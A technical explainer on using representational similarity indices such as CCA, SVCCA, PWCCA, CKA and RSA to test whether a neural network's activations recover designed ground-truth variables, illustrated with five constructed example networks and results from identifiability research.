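# Representational similarity indices (CKA, CCA, RSA) as evidence that a network recovered known ground-truth variables

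## What is compared with what, and five example networks

A representational similarity index is a single number that measures how similar two tables of responses to the same inputs are. Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience use these indices to compare one neural network with another, a network with a brain, or a network with a list of facts about its inputs. To compare a network with facts, an experimenter builds an artificial environment from a few variables, trains a network in it, and computes an index between the network's internal activity and those variables. A high score looks like evidence that the network recovered the variables. The common indices are canonical correlation analysis (CCA) with its variants SVCCA and PWCCA, centered kernel alignment (CKA), and representational similarity analysis (RSA).

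### Activations, and why anyone designs the variables

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit combines the numbers it receives from the previous layer into one number, its activation. A layer of 512 units therefore produces 512 activations for each input, and a thousand inputs produce a table with 1,000 rows and 512 columns, one column per unit. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) represents a unit by its column in this table, the list of its activations over a fixed dataset. A list covering every possible input would describe the unit completely, but it would be impossible to compile, and most of those inputs would be of no interest.

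Training a network to do a task does not assign particular variables to particular units. The position of an object, for example, may be represented by one unit, by a weighted sum of two hundred, or not at all. With photographs and ordinary text, nobody also has the full list of variables that produced the data, so researchers have no definite set to look for. An experimenter who builds the environment has that list and knows the value of every variable for every input.

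*What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) shows why it helps to generate data from known variables. The networks were world models, which learn to predict how their environment will change. Their inputs were 64 × 64 images generated from a few slowly changing coordinates and a highly variable, unrelated distractor. A linear predictor could read the coordinates off the images with an R² of about 0.85 (R² is the share of a variable's variation that a predictor accounts for). So if a trained network's state lacked the coordinates, the reason was not that the images lacked them. One of the networks that lacked them was trained to predict a single value computed from four coordinates. Its R² for the four was 0.10, compared with 0.765 for a network trained to predict all four. Vakalis calls the construction a measurement instrument, which seems right.

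Vakalis took those readings with probes, simple predictors that learn to read a variable from activations. A similarity index is meant to be quicker, giving one number for the whole layer and all the variables without matching units to variables. Neuroscientists had wanted a way to avoid such matching for some time. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), the paper that introduced RSA, begins with the problem of matching the units of a computational model to the channels of a brain recording.

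A single number is also easy to follow over time. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) to find rewards in small environments that were new to it, either 5 × 5 grids or branching mazes. At each of the three layers, they computed kernel alignment, an index of the same family as CKA, between the activations and the true layout of the environment. The alignment rose as the network gained experience of an environment. In the grids it was highest in the second layer, and in the mazes it stayed lower than in the grids. The rise in alignment suggests that the network built a map. As further evidence, Fang and Rajan trained linear decoders to predict the network's position in the grid, and these worked well by the second layer.

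One motive for such tests is the natural abstraction hypothesis. This is the claim that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything relevant to what happens far away, and that a wide variety of learners, human and artificial, arrive at roughly the same summaries. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2021 project plan by John Wentworth, proposes training a predictor or agent in a simulated environment with known abstractions, then looking for those abstractions inside the trained system. One problem the plan leaves open is how to check efficiently that they are there.

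Agreement among learners would not settle the matter. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), an essay that defends a weaker rival view, points out that learners may converge simply because they face similar pressures and have similar data. The measurements are also in doubt. In 2024, researchers at MIT took rising similarity scores between AI models as a sign that the models were approaching a shared picture of reality. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) reports on later work by Maria Brbic and others that traced part of the rise to the way the scores behave in large models. Two networks can also agree with each other while both lack a variable that matters. Comparing a network with designed variables removes that source of doubt, but not the doubt about how the index behaves.

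### The two tables

The activation matrix X has n rows, one per input, and p columns, one per unit of the layer under study. If a layer's activations form a grid, as in networks that process images, the experimenter usually flattens each input's grid into one row. The ground-truth matrix Z also has n rows, for the same inputs in the same order, and k columns, one per variable. Usually k is much smaller than p. For Fang and Rajan's grid, with one row per square, X would be 25 × 512, and a Z containing horizontal and vertical position would be 25 × 2.

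Papers arrange the table differently, which can cause mistakes. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) puts inputs in rows, as here, whereas *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) puts units in rows. A table in one layout must be transposed before it is used with code written for the other. A row can also cover several inputs. In some analyses in *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), a row is an average over all the paths that lead to the same state, which removes variation that the state cannot explain.

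### The statistics the indices rest on

All the later calculations use an example with three variables, z1, z2 and u, each either +1 or −1 with equal probability. In an image of a shape, for instance, z1 could be whether the shape is on the right or the left, z2 whether it is large or small, and u whether the background is bright or dark. The three variables are independent, so their eight combinations are equally frequent, and a table of eight rows represents the whole environment exactly. The ground truth Z consists of z1 and z2. The background u is a nuisance variable, which may affect the activations but is not part of Z.

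Centering a column means subtracting its average from every entry. The usual formulas for CCA and CKA assume that every column of both tables is centered. In the example, the averages are already 0, so centering changes nothing.

The variance of a centered column is the average of its squared entries. For z1 it is 1, and for a unit that outputs 10·z1 it is 100. The covariance of two centered columns is the average of their products, row by row: 10 for z1 and 10·z1, and 0 for z1 and z2, whose product is +1 in half the rows and −1 in the other half. Correlation is the covariance divided by the square roots of both variances, which takes out the scale. For z1 and 10·z1 that gives 10/(1 × 10) = 1, the highest value possible. (Some software divides by n − 1 instead of n when it averages. The factor cancels in a correlation.)

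Two columns can be related even when their correlation is zero. For example, the product z1·z2 is +1 when the two variables agree and −1 when they differ. Its covariance with z2 is the average of z1·z2·z2. Since z2·z2 is always 1, this equals the average of z1, which is 0. Its covariance with z1 is 0 for the same reason. Yet multiplying the product by z1 gives z2 exactly. Correlation measures only linear relations, and this one is nonlinear.

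A linear map turns a table X into a new table XW, whose columns are sums of X's columns weighted by the entries of W. Linear recovery means that some choice of W gives XW = Z exactly, once both tables are centered. Each row of X can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Some linear maps only rotate or reflect these points, which preserves every distance between them. Others stretch the points along some directions, which changes the distances but loses no information, because a second linear map can undo the stretch. A map that flattens a direction completely loses information that no later map can restore.

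The first principal component of the cloud is the direction along which the points vary most, the second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. For two uncorrelated units with variances 100 and 1, the components are the units themselves, and the first accounts for 100/101, or about 99%, of the total variance. The calculation doesn't take into account what the units represent, so a direction can have high variance because of a ground-truth variable, a nuisance variable, or arbitrary scaling.

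### What each index does

CCA finds a weighted sum of the columns of each table such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the score is an average of the correlations. SVCCA first discards the low-variance principal components of each table, then applies CCA; Raghu and colleagues generally kept enough components to cover 99% of the variance. PWCCA, which Morcos and colleagues proposed, weights the average so that a correlation counts more if its direction accounts for more of one chosen table.

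CKA and RSA work on pairs of inputs. The linear form of CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues mostly use, turns each table into a square table of similarities between inputs and measures how well the two square tables agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. RSA, as *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes it, characterises each representation by the distances between its responses to different inputs, and the score is a correlation between the two sets of distances. The square tables are n × n however many columns the original tables have. Comparing a layer with ground truth looks natural largely because a layer of 512 units and a ground truth of two variables yield square tables of the same size.

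These indices are mostly used to compare network representations with each other, rather than with ground-truth variables. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), defines a similarity measure as a function of two network representations and calls the comparison of such pairs the standard setting. Kornblith and colleagues asked whether networks with different random starting points learn similar representations. Morcos and colleagues compared 200 networks with one another. Even the grid-walker study, whose environment has known variables, uses CKA only to compare training runs and relates activations to the variables by regression. Raghu and colleagues compare whole layers with the network's output for a single class, such as firetruck, to find where in the network information about that class forms. This is closer to the ground-truth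 case, but the output is produced by the network and is not a fact about the environment.

Comparing two networks tests whether they are alike, with neither as the standard, whereas comparing a wide layer with a few designed variables treats the variables as the standard and tests whether the layer contains them. The layer may also encode much else, and that is not a failure of recovery. The scale of Z is also the experimenter's choice. Recording position in centimetres instead of metres multiplies that column's variance by 10,000 without changing the network.

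### Networks A to E

The five example networks have activations set by definition rather than by training, so we know in advance what information each one contains and can calculate every index exactly.

| Network | Units | Variances of the units | z1 | z2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | z1, z2 | 1, 1 | linear | linear |
| B | 10·z1, z2 | 100, 1 | linear | linear |
| C | 10·z1, u | 100, 1 | linear | absent |
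| D | z1, z2, 3·u | 1, 1, 9 | linear | linear |
| E | z1, z1·z2 | 1, 1 | linear | only in combination with z1 |

Network A copies the ground truth exactly, so X and Z are the same table. Network B is the same except that its first unit has ten times the range of its second. Dividing that unit by ten gives back Z, so B also recovers both variables linearly.

C also has a unit equal to 10·z1. Its second unit has the same variance as B's but depends on the background. Two images that differ only in the size of the shape produce identical activations in C, so no method could extract z2 from them.

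D contains both ground-truth variables at their original scale, plus a third unit that follows the background three times as strongly. Ignoring that unit recovers Z exactly, but the background accounts for 9/11 of D's variance, about 82%. D is a small version of the case Vakalis built deliberately, in which the wanted coordinates appear alongside a distractor with larger variance.

Neither of E's units correlates with z2, so no weighted sum of them does either, and a linear probe for z2 would do no better than guessing. But E contains the information, because multiplying the two units gives z2. Whether E has recovered the ground truth depends on whether recovery requires z2 to be linearly decodable.

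The variances alone cannot distinguish A from E or B from C, because they are identical within each pair. The clouds of points also match. A and E both occupy the four corners of the same square, and B and C both occupy the four corners of the same long rectangle. Within each pair, only the assignment of inputs to corners differs. For example, changing the input from a large shape on the left to a small one on the left moves the point from (−1, +1) to (−1, −1) in A, and from (−1, −1) to (−1, +1) in E.

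## Stating the recovery claim and choosing an index that fits it

Network B contains z1 at ten times the scale of z2. Both variables can be read from B, but B does not arrange the inputs as the ground truth does, because it turns a square into a long rectangle. "Recovered" always means recovered up to some class of transformations, so it has no definite meaning until the experimenter names the class. The choice of index then follows from Klabunde and colleagues' general rule that a measure should ignore exactly those transformations that count as making no difference and respond to all others.

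### Five claims, from strict to loose

Unit-by-unit recovery is the strictest claim. Each true variable has its own unit, and only the order, sign and scale of the units can vary. *DSReg* (2026), a paper on training world models, aims for a stricter version, in which each learned variable equals one true variable or its negative.

A claim of same geometry means that the layer's cloud of points is the ground truth's cloud after a rotation or reflection and a uniform scaling, so the distances between inputs keep their proportions. For example, rotating A by 45 degrees gives the units (z1 + z2)/√2 and (z1 − z2)/√2. Each unit now depends on both variables, but the four corners still form a square with the same inputs next to each other.

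Some training methods provably recover the geometry. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) studies a method that trains a network to predict its activations for one observation from its activations for a related one, while forcing the activations into a Gaussian distribution. If the true variables are also Gaussian, any network that minimizes the training loss outputs those variables, up to a rotation or reflection. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for world models that include actions, if every direction of the true state is more predictable than any nonlinear function of the state.

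Linear equivalence is looser because the layer may be any invertible linear map of Z, which can stretch the cloud as well as rotate it. Linear recovery, as defined earlier, also allows the layer to contain information besides Z. Nonlinear recovery requires only that some function of the activations gives each variable. One theorem can combine several of these claims. In *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026), a world model recovers its whole state only up to an invertible nonlinear map, but recovers the part relevant to its task up to a linear map and a constant shift.

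| Claim about the layer | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-by-unit recovery | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Same geometry | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Linear equivalence | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Linear recovery | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Nonlinear recovery | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

B is an exception to the order from strict to loose because it passes the unit-by-unit claim, which allows each unit its own scale, but fails the geometry claim, which does not. Under the definition in *DSReg*, which leaves only the order and sign of the units free, B would fail both.

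D fails the top three claims because those claims cover the whole layer, including the background unit. Its first two units alone would pass all five. If a layer has 512 units and the ground truth has two variables, the top three claims require all the activations to lie in a two-dimensional plane. A trained layer that does anything besides encode those two variables will fail them, so linear recovery is usually the claim worth testing.

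A claim of nonlinear recovery is almost too easy to satisfy. If the images determine the variables, the raw pixels satisfy it, and so does any layer that gives different inputs different activations. The claim is informative only if the experimenter limits the complexity of the function that reads out the variables.

### What each index ignores

Kornblith and colleagues tabulated which transformations leave each index unchanged. Their table does not include RSA, so the last row below adds it for Euclidean distances. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) note in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* that rotation leaves this version of RSA unchanged.

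| Index | Any invertible linear map | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | predictor table only | yes | yes |
| CCA | yes | yes | yes |
| SVCCA | if it keeps the same subspace | yes | yes |
| PWCCA | no | no | yes |
| Linear HSIC (CKA before normalisation) | no | yes | no |
| Linear CKA | no | yes | yes |
| CKA with an RBF kernel | no | yes | yes, if the kernel width follows the distances |
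| RSA, Euclidean distances | no | yes | yes |

For example, network A's CKA with the ground truth is 1 because the two tables are identical. Rotating A by 45 degrees or doubling all its activations leaves the score at 1. The doubling quadruples HSIC, but CKA normalises HSIC and so doesn't change. Multiplying only the first unit's activations by ten turns A into B and lowers CKA to about 0.71.

RSA is also sensitive to this stretch. Two images that differ only in the shape's size are as far apart in A as two that differ only in its position, but only a tenth as far apart in B. RSA's invariances depend on the distance measure used. A common alternative to Euclidean distance is one minus the correlation between two rows. This measure changes under rotation because rotating the activations changes each row's average.

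The RBF kernel measures the similarity between two inputs with a function that decreases with the distance between their activations. If the function has a fixed width, doubling the activations changes the score. Kornblith and colleagues avoided this by setting the width to a fraction of the median distance.

CCA gives 1 for A, for the rotated A and for B, because it searches over all weighted sums of the units, and an invertible linear map doesn't change which sums are available. It also ignores content in one table that the other lacks. Raghu and colleagues give the example of a 50-dimensional representation compared with two 200-dimensional ones that each contain those 50 dimensions. The other 150 dimensions are noise in one and useful in the other, but CCA finds 50 correlations of 1 both times. They see this as a flaw in plain CCA and a reason to discard low-variance directions first.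 For a claim of linear recovery it is an advantage, because D should score 1 despite its background unit.

SVCCA loses CCA's invariance because its first step drops low-variance components. Multiplying A's first unit by nine gives that unit 81/82 of the variance (98.8%), so SVCCA with the usual 99% threshold keeps both components. Multiplying it by ten, which gives B, raises its share above 99%, so SVCCA discards z2 before computing any correlation.

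Rotating a layer can change its PWCCA score, though this is easy to miss. PWCCA weights each correlation by the sum, over all units, of the absolute covariance between the unit and the corresponding direction, so the weights depend on the choice of axes. When every correlation is 1, the weights have no effect, so PWCCA also gives 1 for A and any invertible linear map of A. The score can change when the correlations differ. For example, adding A's second unit to its first gives a layer with units z1 + z2 and z2. If we compare this layer with a table containing z1 and the background u, the correlations are 1, along z1, and 0, along z2. Their weights are 1 and 2, so the score is 1/3. Rotating the layer by 45 degrees makes the weights equal and raises the score to 1/2, though it changes no distance between inputs.

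The R² of a regression depends on the direction of prediction, and only predicting the ground truth from the activations tests linear recovery. For D, this gives an R² of 1. Predicting D's activations from the ground truth gives 2/11, or 0.18, because the background accounts for the rest of their variance.

Kornblith and colleagues point out that an index cannot ignore both rotation and the separate scale of each unit without ignoring every invertible linear map, because every such map consists of a rotation, a separate scaling of each axis and another rotation. Standardising every unit to variance 1 before computing CKA does not get around this. It turns B back into A, but if B is first rotated by 45 degrees, both of its units have variance 50.5, so standardising leaves the shape of the long rectangle unchanged and CKA stays at 0.71.

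### The dispute over linear invariance

Raghu and colleagues chose CCA because its invariance to invertible linear transformations allows comparisons between layers that have no natural alignment, such as layers from different architectures. The usual argument for this choice is that the next layer can compensate for such a transformation by changing its weights. That layer multiplies the activations X by a weight matrix W. If X becomes XA, where A is an invertible matrix, replacing W with A⁻¹W leaves the product, and therefore the network's output, unchanged. For example, if A multiplies one unit's activations by ten, the next layer only has to divide its weights for that unit by ten.

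Kornblith and colleagues reply that this is true of a finished network but not of training. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so if training stops early, the solution depends on the scale of the inputs. A layer trained on top of B would learn to use z1 long before z2. They also argue that scale carries information. Networks trained from different random starting points have similar large principal components, and distances between activations are useful in other tasks, such as transferring the style of one image to another. An index that ignores all linear maps gives a pair of networks that match only in their large components the same score as a pair that match only in their small ones. In their experiments, CKA was far better than CCA at matching the corresponding layers of separately trained networks.

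According to Khaous and Wisniewski, the choice among such measures is still open after a decade because nothing outside the comparison determines what a good score would be. Known variables provide an outside standard, which makes much of the dispute irrelevant. Whether B contains z2 does not depend on how fast another layer would learn to use it. What separately trained networks have in common is also irrelevant, since there is no second network. The functional argument does apply, because linear recovery is the claim that some set of weights computes the variable from the representation.

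The experimenter chooses the scale of Z. If the ground truth had contained 10·z1 in place of z1, B would have had a CKA of 1 and A a CKA of 0.71. A difference in scale between a network and Z may therefore reflect only the experimenter's choice, whereas a difference in scale between two networks is a fact about the networks.

Scale matters when the claim is about distances. Suppose a planner chooses actions by how close they bring the activations to those of a goal. With B's activations, its choices would depend heavily on position and hardly at all on size. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* proves that recovering the true variables up to rotation makes optimal planning possible in the space of activations. CKA is the better index for a claim like that, but the experimenter has to justify the scale of each column of Z before seeing the score.

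Khaous and Wisniewski found some evidence that the choice between two indices with the same invariance matters less. They compared speech models with the acoustic layout of vowels, which phoneticians can measure without any model. They used RSA, CKA and Procrustes, a measure based on the best rotation of one table onto another. Rotation did not affect any of the three in their setup. They rescaled each index so that untrained networks marked the bottom of the scale and a perfect match marked the top. The gap between trained models and simple spectral features then had the same sign and a similar size under all three.

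Kornblith and colleagues' objection about sample size still holds when the target is a set of known variables. Once a layer has as many independent units as there are input examples, a linearly invariant index gives every such layer the same score. A variable can also be linearly recoverable but weakly encoded. If B's second unit were z2/1000, CCA would still be 1, although a little noise would obscure z2.

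### What identifiability theory supports

Identifiability theory concerns how far a model's outputs, or its training objective, determine its internal representation. It gives CCA's invariance a formal basis for one large family of models. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) covers models that score each possible label y by the inner product of the final activations f(x) with a label vector g(y), then turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax. The family includes many classifiers and language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

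The proof compares the probabilities of two labels, a and b. The logarithm of their ratio is f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)), because the softmax's normalising term cancels. If a second model, with activations f′ and label vectors g′, gives the same probabilities for every input, then f′(x)·(g′(a) − g′(b)) must equal f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)). For a layer with M units, M pairs of labels give M such equations. If the pairs' difference vectors are linearly independent in both models, which requires at least M + 1 labels, solving the equations gives f′(x) as a fixed invertible matrix times f(x) for every input x. GPT-2 has more than enough labels, with about 50,000 tokens, but a classifier with ten classes and 512 final units has too few.

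When the condition holds, two models with identical outputs have a mean CCA of 1, while their CKA may be lower. This is a good reason to use CCA to compare networks. But *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) points out that the theorem relates two learned representations to each other and doesn't relate either one to the true variables.

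Reizinger and colleagues prove that a classifier's final activations are a linear function of the true variables if it reaches the global minimum of the standard cross-entropy loss and the data meet certain assumptions. The true variables must form a point on a sphere, each class must have a centre there, and the members of a class must scatter around their centre in a particular bell-shaped pattern. The function that produces the network's input from these points must never map two points to the same input. Reizinger and colleagues also analyse a method that gives every training example its own label. If the label vectors have length 1 and the activations are unconstrained, the method recovers the variables up to rotation and uniform scaling. If neither has a fixed length, it recovers them only up to a linear map. Fixing the length of the label vectors can therefore determine whether the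 theory supports a claim about geometry or only one about linear recovery.

Reizinger and colleagues simulated supervised learning with 100 classes and found that a linear map from the activations to the true variables reached an R² of 99.8% for five variables, 97.2% for ten and 82.1% for twenty. With five variables, it fell to 65.5% when the classes were very tightly clustered, which the assumptions allow. On standard image datasets with known variables, the correlation between predicted and true horizontal position was 0.99 for the simple shapes of dSprites, but a linear map from the raw pixels already reached 0.92. For vertical position in photographs of a robot arm, the correlation was 0.71. They left out periodic variables such as orientation, since a network may represent an angle on a curve. A linear test against an angle recorded in degrees could therefore miss a network that represents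 its sine and cosine perfectly.

All these theorems assume exact equality or a perfect optimum, and real training reaches neither. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, showed that two models can have dissimilar representations even when their output distributions are close in KL divergence, the usual measure of difference between probability distributions. They constructed two models whose activations form clusters, one per label, in different orders. As they lengthened the label vectors, both models became more confident in the same answers. The KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean CCA stayed at or below 0.001. The models disagreed on labels with tiny probabilities, which KL divergence gives little weight.

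Two image classifiers produced by ordinary training had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean CCA of only 0.55. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one classifier's representation and between cars and horses in the other's.

The follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), replaces KL divergence with the distance between the two models' logits, the scores before the softmax. Its theorem says that

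mean CCA ≥ 1 − d²/(m·μ),

where d² is the average squared distance between the two models' centered logits, m is the number of units in the final layer, and μ is the variance of one model's logits along the weakest of the m directions in which they vary. For example, with m = 10, μ = 0.5 and d² = 0.5, the mean CCA must be at least 0.9. If μ is very small, the bound is useless unless the logits are almost identical.

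The theorem covers only the final layer, and it requires more labels than units and two layers of equal width. When no probability is close to zero, a small KL divergence bounds the logit distance, but only weakly. Even if every label's probability is always at least 1%, the bound on d² is about 8,500 times the divergence. The theorem's converse does not hold, since a mean CCA of 1 does not imply that two models give the same outputs.

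An experiment in the same paper shows that a low CCA can accompany the loss of a variable. Nielsen and colleagues trained a network to recognise both the species of birds in generated images and one visible attribute, such as crest colour. They then trained other networks to imitate its species predictions. The imitators trained with KL divergence named the species correctly 93% of the time, slightly more often than the original. But a linear probe could read the attribute from them only 6% of the time, against 92% for the original and 3% for guessing. Their mean CCA with the original was 0.42. Imitators trained on the logits, with an absolute-error loss, had a mean CCA of 0.99 and a probe accuracy of 75%. So good task performance did not show that a network had kept a variable, and even with a CCA of 0.99, probe accuracy was 17 points below the original's.

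The theory partly supports using CCA for ground-truth comparisons. It shows that an index should ignore linear maps when comparing the final layers of these models, and that under some conditions such a layer will match the true variables up to a linear map. The theory does not cover the middle layers, which many experimenters study, and Nielsen and colleagues noted in 2025 that identifiability there is an open problem. For a middle layer, the only argument for CCA is therefore that it fits the definition of linear recovery.

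### Matching the index to the claim

SVCCA and PWCCA do not correspond exactly to any of the five claims, because SVCCA's result depends on where the truncation is set and PWCCA's intermediate scores depend on the axes. Nonlinear recovery has no suitable index. Mutual information is unchanged by any invertible map, including nonlinear ones, but Kornblith and colleagues reject it as a way to compare layers because it gives every pair of layers the same value in a network whose layers are all invertible. In the table, k is the number of ground-truth variables.

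| Claim | What can test it | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-by-unit recovery | None of these indices; match units to variables one to one | CKA, CCA and Euclidean RSA all give the rotated A a perfect score |
| Same geometry | Linear CKA, or RSA with Euclidean distances | The score depends on the scale chosen for each column of Z; RSA with rank correlation checks only the order of the distances |
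| Linear equivalence | Mean CCA, plus a check that the layer varies in only k directions | CCA alone would pass D |
| Linear recovery | Mean CCA over k correlations, or regression from activations to variables | Both need many more inputs than units |
| Nonlinear recovery | None of these indices; use a nonlinear probe of limited complexity | Without the limit, raw pixels usually pass |

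## Computing CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA

CCA is suited to testing claims of linear recovery, but published versions differ in what they discard, how they weight the correlations and what they divide by. Network C contains no information about z2, yet it scores 0.5 against the ground truth in some versions and a perfect 1 in others.

### From two tables to a list of correlations

The statistician Harold Hotelling described CCA in 1936. Software doesn't have to search for the best-correlated pairs of weighted sums one by one, because a short calculation finds them all at once. Kornblith and colleagues set it out as follows:

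1. Center every column of X and Z.
2. Orthonormalise each table. This replaces its columns with new ones that have length 1, are uncorrelated with one another, and allow exactly the same weighted sums as before. Call the results Q_X and Q_Z. (A standard routine, the QR decomposition, does this.)
3. Multiply the transpose of Q_X by Q_Z. Each entry of the product is the correlation between one column of Q_X and one column of Q_Z.
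4. Take the singular values of the product. These are the canonical correlations ρ1, ρ2 and so on, from highest to lowest.

Step 4 in effect rotates the columns within each table so that each column correlates with at most one column of the other table. The singular values are the correlations between these paired columns.

In the eight-row example, the column z1 has length √8 and B's first column has length 10√8. Step 2 turns both into z1/√8, which removes the factor of ten before the two tables are multiplied. For both A and B, the product is a 2 × 2 table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so both canonical correlations are 1. C has u in place of z2, which leaves a single 1 in the table and gives correlations of 1 and 0. D has a third column, the background, which only adds a row of zeros, so both of its correlations are still 1.

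None of these four products needs step 4, because each original unit already matches at most one variable. Rotating A by 45 degrees makes every entry of the product 0.71 or −0.71, but the singular values are still both 1.

Step 2 can go wrong when some units are copies of others or never change. Once the first of two identical columns is in Q_X, the second adds only rounding error. Scaling that error up to length 1 creates a column of noise, which may correlate with a ground-truth variable by chance. Dropping any direction whose variance is zero to within rounding error prevents this.

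Some software instead adds a small constant to each unit's variance, which is a form of ridge CCA. The constant has to be far smaller than the activation variance due to the layer's most weakly encoded variable. If only one unit encodes a variable, and that unit encodes nothing else, a constant equal to the unit's variance lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.71.

### From the list to one number

Two summaries are common, the mean correlation and the mean squared correlation:

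mean CCA = (ρ1 + … + ρk) / k

mean squared CCA = (ρ1² + … + ρk²) / k

Suppose a layer has two units, z1 + u and z2. The first has a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with z1, and the second is z2 itself. Mean CCA is then 0.85 and mean squared CCA is 0.75.

The squared version is easier to interpret because, as Kornblith and colleagues show, it equals the R² of a linear regression that predicts the orthonormalised columns of one table from the other. If the ground-truth variables are uncorrelated with one another, it is the average of their R² values. Here the layer predicts z2 with an R² of 1 and z1 with an R² of 0.5, so the average is 0.75.

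This link breaks when the ground-truth variables are correlated. Suppose the experimenter had recorded z1 and z1 + 0.1·z2 instead of z1 and z2. Network C would predict the first with an R² of 1 and the second with an R² of 0.99, yet both CCA summaries would stay at 0.5. CCA orthonormalises the variables, so the small part of the second that the first can't explain counts as a full direction. C does lack information about z2, but it would be almost perfect for someone who only wanted to predict the two recorded variables.

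Either summary can hide differences between layers. A mean CCA of 0.5 can come from correlations of 1 and 0, as in C, or from 0.5 and 0.5, where the layer encodes both variables badly. The mean squared correlations, 0.5 and 0.25, distinguish these two cases. Neither summary distinguishes C from a layer with the units z1 + z2 and u, whose correlations are also 1 and 0. That layer does not encode z1 − z2, and it predicts each variable with an R² of 0.5.

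The right denominator for a CCA score against designed variables is k, the number of variables the network was supposed to recover. Some conventions divide by the smaller of the two dimensions instead. This is usually also k, because most layers have more units than there are variables, but the choice matters when the layer has fewer than k directions available. For example, if the variables are z1 and z2, a layer consisting of the single unit z1 has only one canonical correlation, which is 1. Dividing by the smaller dimension gives a perfect score even though z2 is missing, while dividing by k gives 0.5. Dividing by the smaller dimension may be reasonable when comparing two networks, since it avoids penalising the narrower one for its width.

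### SVCCA and the 99% threshold

Researchers had already used CCA to compare modelled with measured brain activity when Raghu and colleagues applied it to neural network layers. Trained layers have many directions with very little variance, which Raghu and colleagues considered mostly noise, but CCA weights these the same as the others. SVCCA therefore first reduces each table to its highest-variance directions, usually enough to explain 99% of the variance, and then takes the mean of the canonical correlations between the reduced tables.

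Their experiments supported the idea that a layer's accuracy depends mostly on a few directions. They trained two image classifiers from different random starting points and used SVCCA to find the directions that corresponding layers shared. In a layer of 512 units, keeping only the first 25 of these directions gave nearly the same accuracy as keeping the whole layer. They also compared each layer during training with its final state and found that layers near the input settled first, so they tried freezing the early layers one after another during training. This saved computation and improved accuracy on new images.

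Raghu (2017) gave a simpler illustration for a general audience in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with SVCCA*. The two most active units in one network did not clearly correspond to the two most active in another, but the leading directions SVCCA found in the two networks were almost identical.

These conclusions are about what networks share with each other, or with themselves at another time. If a classifier works almost as well with 25 directions as with 512, discarding the rest has little effect on such comparisons. But a test of whether a layer contains a particular variable can then miss it, because the variable may be present at low variance.

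In both B and C, the first unit holds 100/101 of the variance, so SVCCA drops the second, which is z2 in B and the background in C. The retained data are then identical for the two networks, so every later choice gives them the same score. Averaging over the one retained direction gives both a score of 1, even though C does not contain z2. Dividing by k gives both 0.5, which is correct for C but too low for B, which does contain z2.

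The truncation removes nothing from A and D because none of their units is weak enough to fall below the threshold. But if D's third unit were 15·u instead of 3·u, the background would account for 225/227 of the variance, or 99.1%. SVCCA would then keep only the background, and the score would be 0 even though z1 and z2 would each still have their own unit.

Raghu and colleagues describe the threshold as 99% of the variance in their main text, but the formula in their appendix sums singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations. Under that formula, B's first unit accounts for only 10/11 of the total, or 91%, so SVCCA keeps both units. B then scores 1 and C scores 0.5, as they should. These correct scores depend on the scale of the first unit, since a first unit of 100·z1 would make the formula drop z2 again. *Introduction*, a tutorial for the code behind SVCCA and PWCCA, also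 sums singular values but labels the result the fraction of variance explained.

The denominator varies too. The formula in the SVCCA paper divides by the size of the smaller layer, which, read literally, would be k for a ground-truth comparison. The tutorial averages over the retained directions, as does *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025), a study of vision and language models that reports the score with ten directions. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) keeps the top ten components of each table, squares the correlations and divides by ten. With a ground truth of two variables, code written that way could not give a score above 0.2.

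Truncating the ground truth is a separate mistake, and it is easy to make because SVCCA treats both tables alike. If the experimenter had recorded z1 on a scale ten times finer, the first column of Z would be 10·z1, and z2 would hold less than 1% of the variance. SVCCA would then delete z2 from the ground truth. Averaging over the retained directions would give C a score of 1, and lacking z2 would not lower any network's score.

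### PWCCA and the choice of weights

A year after SVCCA, Morcos and colleagues proposed a weighted average of the correlations that needs no threshold. They argued that a plain mean treats every direction as equally important to the layer, and so underestimates the similarity of layers that use only part of their width. To check this, they compared layers during training with their final state. Many of the correlations were still changing long after performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that had settled early stayed stable, while the 100 least settled kept drifting, so they treated the drifting directions as noise.

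PWCCA gives each correlation a weight:

PWCCA = (α1ρ1 + … + αcρc) / (α1 + … + αc), where αi = Σj |⟨hi, xj⟩|

Here c is the smaller of the two tables' column counts, xj is the j-th column of the chosen table, and hi is the i-th canonical direction in that table, scaled to length 1. The angle brackets denote the dot product of two columns. A direction therefore gets a large weight if many units vary along it, or if a few units with a large range do.

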